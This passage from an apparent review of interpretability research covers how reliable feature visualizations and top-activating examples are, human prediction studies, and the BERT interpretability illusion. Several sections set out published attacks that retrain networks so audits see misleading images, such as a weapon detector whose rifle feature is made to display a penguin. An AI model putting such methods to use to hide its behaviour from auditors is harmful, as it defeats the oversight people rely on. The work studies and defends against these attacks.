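| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise at the start of the search | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
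| Image later in the search | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

On a photograph, E closes gate B, so A copies the feather unit. The search starts from noise, which E classifies as synthesised, so gate C closes and A copies the doughnut unit. The search can then raise A only by making the image more like a doughnut. The image never looks natural enough to switch E, because synthesised images remain easy to tell from photographs throughout the search.

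Geirhos and colleagues trained the detector on photographs and on images from different stages of 35,000 searches. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then gave every unit in the last layer a circuit of this kind, so that each one displayed another unit's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%. They could also make the search produce the *Mona Lisa* by replacing D with a unit whose weights stored the picture.

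A second method needs no detector, because synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest level seen on natural images. In a ResNet-50, this made the synthesised images for all 512 units of one layer look nearly the same, without changing the network's accuracy.

### What the peak leaves open

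Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could solve the problem. They assumed a perfect search that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and reports both values. A user must then predict the activation on another input.

Always guessing the midpoint between the two values gives an error of at most half the range. The researchers proved that no method of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any such method and any unit, another unit has identical synthesised images, but the method's error on it is at least half the range.

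A case with one input number shows why. Two units can both have an activation of 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. One stays close to 0 until the input is almost 1 and then rises sharply, while the other rises almost at once and then stays close to 1. At an input of 0.5, the first is nearly off and the second is nearly fully on, so a user who sees only the highest and lowest points, which are the same for both units, can't even tell which end of the range the activation is closer to.

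Only very strong assumptions help predict a unit's activation. Knowing that the activation always rises with the input doesn't help, since that is true of both units here. The activation can be fully predicted if it is a straight-line function of a single input number, but no realistic image feature is. A strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change would at least make it possible to tell whether the activation is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

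This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for an unknown unit, but it doesn't show that synthesised images usually mislead. People can predict the behaviour of some real units from them better than chance. Training may tend to produce units whose peaks are informative, but Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open and know of no way to tell in advance whether a given unit's peak is informative. They found modest evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units in InceptionV1, people tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search, with a correlation of −0.36.

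### Fakes without extra parts

An auditor could discover the fooling circuit by inspecting the network's structure. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that leaves the structure unchanged. It retrains the existing weights so that the gradient leads from the usual starting noise to an image the attacker chooses.

If $q$ is the current image, described by its pixels or waves, and $q^t$ is the target, they want the gradient to be

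$$\nabla f(q) = \gamma\,(q^t - q)$$

along the whole route between them. Every step then covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is a tenth, only about 12% of the distance is left after 20 steps. A second term in the training objective keeps activations on real images close to their original values. The two aims can coexist because the route runs through images that look nothing like photographs.

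In a ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues made the synthesised image for "wolf spider" resemble a target photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The image had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. Giving the fake more weight in training soon lowered accuracy much further, to 71.52% at one setting and 52.09% at another, and didn't keep improving the image. Small networks also lost more accuracy. Among 16 networks trained on a simpler set of images, one of the smallest lost about 51 percentage points, while the widest lost between 2 and 5.

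They also staged an audit of a weapon detector built on CLIP, which had learned from deliberately false labels that assault rifles are not weapons. In the original model, the synthesised image for the rifle feature showed a rifle, which could have alerted an auditor. After the manipulation, the image showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly and the detector still missed every rifle.

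The real images that most activated each feature revealed the manipulation. None of the top 100 test images for the rifle feature showed a penguin, and roughly nine in ten were the same as before the manipulation. For the wolf spider unit, about seven in ten were the same, and a Dalmatian had moved into first place. Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose checking synthesised images against real ones.

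That check fails against ProxPulse, an attack that Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) designed in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* to change both. It too retrains the existing weights. The attacker picks a few target photographs and trains all the channels in a layer to activate more strongly on those photographs and on every image very close to them. This creates a new peak that the search can reach and changes which real images activate the channels most.

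After Nanfack and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an older image classifier, most channels in the attacked layer had the same top real examples and nearly the same synthesised image. Accuracy fell from 56.52% to 56.0% when they attacked the fifth convolutional layer and to 55.7% when they attacked the fourth.

Whether the new top examples are misleading depends on the layer. In the fifth layer, the ranking of images by activation stayed fairly similar overall (a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means no change). The channels mostly behaved as before, so the new top examples misrepresented them. In the fourth layer, the correlation was −0.28, which suggests that the channels themselves had changed, so the new examples may partly be an accurate picture of the altered channels.

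Nanfack and colleagues found that keeping only the 30% of weights that mattered most to one channel attacked with ProxPulse largely restored the channel's original synthesised image. They then designed another attack, CircuitBreaker, that also distorts this reduced version of the network.

### Networks nobody has tampered with

Someone deliberately rigged all of these networks. A researcher who studies a model from a trusted source has little reason to expect a hidden doughnut unit, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that such sabotage may rarely be plausible. But the attacks work because good behaviour on photographs places few limits on what a network does with very different images, and this is also true of networks trained in the ordinary way.

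Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised images for output units such as "cat" and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

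Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a picture can show a cat without the colours and textures of a photograph. A difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects. If the network processes the picture through a different path to reach "cat", the picture is poor evidence of how the network recognises cats in photographs, even if it clearly shows a cat.

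The test covers only ten classes in one old network and uses the 2017 Fourier method, so it doesn't show how MACO or VITAL would do. VITAL might well score higher, because it explicitly matches activations in earlier layers. The comparison also goes position by position, and synthesised images often repeat the same part across the picture, so some of the gap may come from layout rather than missing features.

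Even so, the finding largely answers the objection that these images are unreliable only after deliberate tampering. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside real examples. Real examples pass the similarity test automatically because they are natural images, and viewers have generally predicted a unit's behaviour better from them than from synthesised ones.

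## What people learn from looking at the examples

The evidence that real examples help people more than synthesised images comes mainly from experiments in which viewers study a unit's examples and then predict how it will respond to new pictures. This is a stricter test than asking people to name what the examples share, because their predictions can be checked against the unit's measured activation.

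### Choosing between two pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version of the experiment. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit very strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant has to choose which one activates the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

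Ten people took the test on units from InceptionV1. They chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs as examples and 82% with images synthesised by the 2017 method, but were close to chance with no examples. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often highly confident with photographs than with synthesised images.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91% against 72%. Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. A single strongly activating photograph, with no weakly activating images beside it, gave 73%, while a single synthesised image gave about 65%.

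The photographs had an advantage because the new pictures were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison, since the aim is to explain how a network responds to ordinary images. They tested only one method of synthesising images, which is older than MACO and VITAL. They also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new pictures from opposite extremes, so 92% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding.

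The researchers wrote that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". Three participants mentioned afterwards that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

### Covering part of a picture

Someone who picks the right photograph of a dog may not know whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a task in which people choose between two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit. One copy has a square covering the part where it reduces the activation most, and the other has a square covering the part where it reduces the activation least. Fel and colleagues later used this task to test MACO.

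In this experiment, with 323 online participants, people who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. People who saw photographs, synthesised images or a mixture of the two were right 66% to 68% of the time, with no significant difference between these groups. Blurring everything in the example photographs except the most important patch didn't help. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

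Even without examples, people scored 60%. A person who knows nothing about the unit can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with the main object least hidden would score 63%. With examples, people scored about seven points higher than without them, but only three to five points higher than this simple rule would. A square of fixed size can't isolate every pattern a unit might respond to, so a better-fitted cover might have shown a larger benefit.

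### Bigger networks and less extreme pictures

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to understand, as they might be if each feature could have its own unit. The researchers ran the two-picture test on 767 units from nine image models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

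People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time on every model. Model size and training data made no practical difference, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. Synthesised images were again less helpful than photographs for every model.

The study was more revealing when it used harder pictures. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same examples but took the new pictures from less extreme points in the unit's range, first the 99th percentile and then the 95th and 85th. In a collection of 50,000 images, the picture at the 99th percentile is roughly the 500th strongest, so it still activates the unit more than almost all the others. Yet accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthesised examples it fell close to chance.

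Doing well on a unit's extremes also didn't reliably predict doing well on the rest of its range. The researchers considered whether the harder pictures might belong to a separate cluster of activations with its own cause, but the activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak. That makes the test fair, though there could still be two causes whose activations overlap. Either way, the familiar 80% describes how well people predict a unit's most extreme responses.

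### A program in place of viewers

Experiments like these are slow and expensive. The nine-model comparison cost at least $12,000. Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to name just two autoencoder features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water, and to predict the features' activations on patches of new images. Participants took 25 minutes on average.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the viewer with a program that measures how alike two images look. It agreed fairly well with people's choices on early layers of one network, but less well on later ones. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. For each new picture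 $q$, their program calculates

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

where $E^+$ is the set of strongly activating examples, $E^-$ is the set of weakly activating ones, and $s$ is the average similarity between the picture and a set. The probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

Here $q^+$ is the picture that actually activates the unit more, and $q^-$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability moves away from one half. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of pictures.

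The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the program to choose new units that people should find especially easy or hard, and tests with 236 participants confirmed both predictions. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. InceptionV1 had the highest score, and models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6.

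However, a high score doesn't require a learned concept. Even an untrained network scored well above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour, which is easy to match by eye.

The formula can also give the right answer for a reason unrelated to what activates the unit. Suppose the correct picture has a similarity of 0.2 to both sets of examples, so its $\Delta$ is zero. The wrong picture has a similarity of 0.2 to the strongly activating set and 0.6 to the weakly activating set, so its $\Delta$ is −0.4. The program scores the correct picture 0.4 higher only because the wrong one resembles the weakly activating images, and people can choose the same way.

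### Right answers without the informative examples

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do with this shortcut. They repeated the two-picture test on two of the nine models from 2023, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so a viewer who could succeed only by understanding it should have scored 50%, which is chance.

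On ResNet-50, 62 participants gave 2,480 answers and were right 60.0% of the time. On ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants gave 1,840 answers and were right 53.6% of the time. Both results were significantly above chance.

Participants can choose the correct image by elimination. In one trial from the 2023 study, the weakly activating images make it easy to see that the unit is not a corn detector. A viewer can reject the new picture that resembles them and choose the other, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. Elimination probably accounts for some of the correct answers that surprised Borowski and colleagues. It doesn't overturn their main finding, because photographs also beat synthesised images when participants saw only one strongly activating image and had no weakly activating ones to use for elimination.

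Comparisons between models are less reliable, because elimination helped more on one model than on the other. In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues compare each score with the model's own baseline, the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23.

ResNet-50 loses its lead over ViT-B/32 when their scores are corrected for baseline, though the size of the reversal depends on the method of correction. Subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, but this ignores that ResNet-50 had less room to improve, with a baseline only 40 points below a perfect score, compared with about 46 for ViT-B/32. As a share of the available room, both models gained between 57% and 58%, which is practically a tie. Correcting the other seven models' scores would require measuring their baselines too.

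### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. The first measures localisability, which is how well people can point to where a feature is active in a new image. The second measures semanticity, which is how well they can describe the feature in their own words.

The researchers tested six vision transformers. Two were supervised models trained on labelled photographs, one small (ViT-S) and one medium-sized (ViT-B). The other four were medium-sized foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

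All the features came from sparse autoencoders. To compare similar features across models, the team took one photograph from each of 559 groups of classes and selected the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of it. This produced nearly 6,000 features. For each one, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it is active in them. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

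In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap, which they made by hiding random parts of the image and recording the effect on the feature. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $m$ is the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average, the score is

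$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m \\[6pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - m}{1 - m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click scores 1 if it lands on the most active pixel and 0.5 if it lands on a pixel of average activation. Suppose a feature's activation is concentrated in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile of activation then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. If the activation is spread out and only half the pixels are below average, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

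Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance level, but by the formula, random clicks would average 0.35 on the concentrated feature and 0.5 on the spread-out one. The difference puts models with concentrated features at a slight disadvantage, so it can't explain why those models came out ahead.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is how well the description matches crops from the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP. Descriptions of other features would average 0.19, and the actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Agreement is the similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median for each model, except for confidence, which is an average.

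| Model | Localisability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on pointing and on both measures of description. The models ranked similarly on all three measures, even though pointing and describing are very different tasks. Six other models that match images with text also ranked ViT-B's descriptions first and SigLIP's last among the five medium-sized models, so the result doesn't depend on using CLIP to score them.

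The pointing result depends more on the heatmaps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first (73.8%), but DINOv3 (72.4%) and CLIP (72.2%) were close behind and now ahead of ViT-S. The lower scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are therefore well supported, but DINOv3 and CLIP may trail only slightly. The photographs, the autoencoders' training data and the ranking of features by importance all came from ImageNet, which may suit a model trained to name objects in photographs better than one trained for general use.

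Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well a model classifies or segments images. They conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability, but six models are too few to establish that. Their correlations with classification accuracy, between −0.48 and −0.60, are about as negative as the one Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models with the automatic measure. In both studies, better performance brought no gain in interpretability.

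The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features' activations were within an image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with localisability and 0.99 with plausibility. A compact area of activation gives a viewer something definite to look at, such as a beak or a patch of fur. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored about nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing.

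This also limits what the pointing task can measure. A feature for indoor scenes or for dusk might be active over most of a photograph, and a person could understand it perfectly without being able to say where it is strongest. A low score can therefore mean that people misunderstood the feature or that its meaning has no particular location. A viewer who always clicks on the main object may also do quite well without understanding anything, as the simple rules did in the covering test. Testing people who had seen no examples would show how much this raises scores.

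### Feeling sure and being right

Of the six models, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 came last on localisability and agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Participants were slightly less confident about ViT-B, which had the highest localisability and agreement. Across the study, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). A person's confidence is therefore slight evidence that a description fits, but far too weak to replace a test.

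In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthesised images. This may be because Borowski and colleagues told participants after every trial which picture was correct, so they could learn when to trust their impressions. Someone who reads a feature page and thinks of a description for a set of similar pictures gets no such correction.

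The same caution applies to ratings of how clear a set of images looks. Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models describe generated images for 100 randomly chosen autoencoder features and rate their clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The raters scored images from Zhou and colleagues' own method higher than those from MACO. Such ratings show that viewers see a common theme, but not that the theme activates the feature.

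Agreement between viewers has a similar weakness, because people can all name the same wrong property when the photographs share several. Plausibility wouldn't reveal the mistake, because CLIP compares the description with the same photographs. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP can't establish what a feature represents, and that there is no reliable way to check a written description using the models themselves.

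### Close comparisons and weak activations

Separating properties that usually occur together requires pictures that are alike in most other respects. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) built a test from pairs of images that a vision model represents in nearly the same way overall, but that differ strongly in how much they activate one autoencoder feature. In their example, two features are active on almost identical images and regions, but one represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is.

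The viewer in this test was GPT-5.6-Terra, an AI model from OpenAI. The test used DINOv3 features and photographs of North American birds. The model chose the right image 66.3% of the time after seeing the top examples with the active regions marked, and 73.0% of the time when images with low activation were added.

In the older experiments, low-activation images let viewers choose by elimination, but here they probably add real information. When both new pictures show similar birds, a viewer can't easily reject one for having an unrelated subject. Comparing examples with and without the feature can show which detail matters.

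Gu and colleagues also strengthened and weakened the feature and used an image generator to show the result. Adding these pictures to the other examples raised an AI model's accuracy a little further, to 74.8%. On the more varied photographs of ImageNet, where top examples alone gave 74.7%, adding the generated pictures slightly lowered accuracy. They seem most useful for subtle features, although the model's accuracy is only an indirect guide to how much people would benefit.

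Of these image experiments, only the harder version of the 2023 test shows how well people understand a feature's weaker activations, and they did badly on it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined weaker activations in text, using 56 autoencoder features from a small language model. A viewer sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's range, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

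People found the odd passage 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest tenths, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance. These results are more encouraging than those from image models, but the tests differ. In the 2023 experiment, people had to use the strongest examples to predict weaker responses. Here they compared weak examples with one another, so their success shows only that the weak examples have something in common. The viewers were also the researchers themselves, who know far more about such features than most people.

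A variant of the test suggests that passages that activate a feature strongly often differ in content from those that activate it weakly. The language model Llama 3.1 70B received five passages that all activated the feature, four from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. It picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If activation strength had nothing to do with content, it would have been right about 20% of the time.

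### Predicting what the feature does

In all of these tasks, participants judge when or where a feature is active. The covering test comes closest to testing cause and effect, but it changes the picture and has participants judge the unit's activation, not the network's answer. Colin and colleagues selected features that contribute to classification but did not ask participants to predict that contribution.

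Paulo and Belrose also say that the usual tests for language models are correlational and may miss a feature's effect on the output. A viewer could identify every passage that activates the "primary" feature in Gemma-2 and still not know that amplifying it makes the model repeat "school". To test this understanding, researchers would have to show people the examples, change the feature's activation and ask them to predict the model's output.

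## Why the strongest activations can suggest the wrong meaning

A reader can correctly name what a unit's top examples share and still be wrong about what the unit means. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which describes a neuron in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The neuron's top examples had an obvious theme in each corpus, but the theme differed from one corpus to the next.

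### One neuron, three themes

BERT places a special marker at the start of each sentence. The activations of the final layer's 768 neurons at that marker serve as a summary of the sentence. The researchers computed this summary for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what songs mean, including ones by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The top sentences from the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who had only one of these corpora would have had no reason to doubt the theme they found in it.

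To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

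| Source of the sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The samples are small, with only five to eight neuron results from each corpus, but the gap between the first two rows and the third is too large for the small samples to explain.

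A random direction gives every neuron an arbitrary weight, so there is no reason to think that BERT uses it as a unit of meaning. Yet random directions did just as well as neurons, so a clear theme among the top examples is no evidence that a neuron is special. If neurons had been compared only with random sentences, 80% against 14% would have looked like strong evidence that they encode concepts. Neurons may still have meaning, since an arbitrary direction can partly line up with several meaningful ones. But to show that a neuron or feature is a better unit of meaning than an arbitrary direction, a researcher has to test it against random directions and find that it does better.

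### Where the themes come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using BERT's summary alone. The four corpora therefore occupy different regions of the space, and the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each corpus.

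A second cause explains why there are themes at all, not just why they differ. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours. Similarly, the most northerly houses in a city may look alike because they are all in one district, although their style has nothing to do with being in the north.

To test this, the researchers measured how similar the top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. They then scored the overlap between the two sets of measurements, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero. This is reasonable evidence that neighbouring sentences contribute to the themes, but weaker evidence for the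 researchers' conclusion that they are the main source.

Unusual sentences also appear repeatedly in the top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. However, the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

The third cause is that annotators can see patterns that aren't there. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

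The researchers also distinguish three ways BERT could represent a concept, all of which can produce the same top ten examples. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

Telling them apart requires looking at the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, only two of which are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron and word pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in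 all four. Chance would produce almost no pairs that are steady in all four corpora, so some global directions exist, but most trends that hold in one corpus don't hold in all four.

### What a broader corpus can fix

A more varied probe corpus is the obvious remedy. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used 10,000 passages from the Pile, which combines many collections of code, books, academic writing and other text. They studied neurons that help a model predict one particular word, such as "only", and kept the 20 passages that most activated each neuron. Of the 50 sets for which they give a count, all drew on at least two of the Pile's collections, and most drew on three to five.

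They argue that their approach may avoid the BERT illusion, partly because of this variety and partly because a neuron tied to one output word is likely to behave consistently. Their arguments are both plausible, but they didn't test whether each collection would have given the same theme. They also point out that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

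The BERT results suggest this would be common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than anything in the other, so a single ranking of both corpora would have shown one theme and hidden the second. A broad corpus therefore helps most when researchers rank each part separately, and neuron 221 looked suspicious only because they had done so.

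### Twenty examples out of ten thousand

Even within one corpus, the top examples are a tiny share of the inputs that activate a feature. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and its page shows the 20 strongest activations, of which 19 match the label. The page then covers 0.2% of the activations. The full set might look like this:

| Activation | Tokens | Matching the label | Share matching |
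|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (average 8) | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| Medium (average 4) | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60% |
| Weak (average 1) | 7,000 | 2,025 | 29% |
| All | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |

The page shows the strong activations accurately, but the label fits only 40% of all activations. Showing the top 100 examples instead of the top 20 wouldn't help, because they would all still be strong. A random sample of 20 would contain about eight that fit the label, and the chance of 19 or more fitting is about one in three million.

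Weighting each token by its activation raises the matching share from 40% to 56%, and ignoring the weak activations raises it to 66%, but the label still fits far less well than the page suggests.

Real features show a similar decline, though its size varies. Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of the first four features they discuss. The scale ran from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations all fitted the label well, and the fit worsened as activation fell.

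The team offers several possible reasons. Weaker activations may represent lower confidence or related ideas, the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations. Only the last is a mistake about the feature's meaning, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which reason applies.

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most, and setting very weak ones to zero can improve the fit without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. This is a good reason to discount the bottom row of the table, but not the middle row.

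*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that didn't show up in the examples that most activated an output neuron, but did show up in examples with moderate activation. Some of the moderate examples broke the misleading pattern the model had learned, and training on them improved its performance on the groups for which it had done badly.

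Top images can also miss one of a neuron's subjects. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) examined neuron 3 in the last layer before the output of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Some of the neuron's concepts were recognisable in its top ImageNet images, but spiders were not. The researchers found spiders by synthesising images. Their program looks for an image that activates the neuron and also resembles a chosen class, so a spider appearing in the picture proves little. The relevant evidence is how strongly the picture activates the neuron, and photographs of spiders would be a better test.

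### Several meanings in one neuron

The 2023 paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* attributes the BERT illusion to subtle polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron is easy to recognise when its meanings are mixed among the top examples. But if one meaning produces activations between 8 and 10 and another produces activations between 5 and 7, the top examples may show only the first meaning.

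When the examples mix several meanings, researchers can sort them into groups. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV3. They grouped images that produced similar activity across all 2,048 channels of the layer, then averaged the activity in each group to get a new direction. Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three pictures of net-like patterns. The method produced one direction for apples and one for sport, and the images furthest along each direction showed only that subject.

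The number of meanings the method finds depends partly on its threshold for separating groups. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, some with scuba divers. A low threshold gave two concepts and a higher one gave a single concept, and neither answer is clearly wrong. The method also discards outliers and any group with fewer than five images. For neuron 35, this removed the net-like pictures, so the two concepts it found describe only 52 of the 100 images that activated the neuron most strongly.

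Eight people, three of them experts, could always pick out an image that belonged to a different group, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. That shows the groups are coherent, but the test was small and gives no evidence about images outside the top 100.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). Their method takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, rather than a short list of top examples. It sorts the passages into five groups by meaning and has a language model label each group. OpenAI had previously described one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

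The team then had a language model write new text for each label and measured how often the neuron was more active on that text than on unrelated text, where 50% is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 85%, compared with 64% for an older method that writes one label. This comparison is unfair because the new method gets five attempts and the older method gets one. The five labels averaged 65%, about the same as the older method. When the team tested neurons with labels written for other neurons, the best of five also scored 65%. The fair comparison is between 85% and the 65% from other neurons' labels, which is still good evidence that at least one of the labels captures something real.

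The BERT results show that when passages are grouped by overall meaning, two groups may differ in topic even though the neuron responds to the same detail in both. A better method is to group examples by what caused the activation. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) does this by multiplying each number in the neuron's input by the neuron's weight for it, so that only the parts of the input that the neuron uses affect the grouping.

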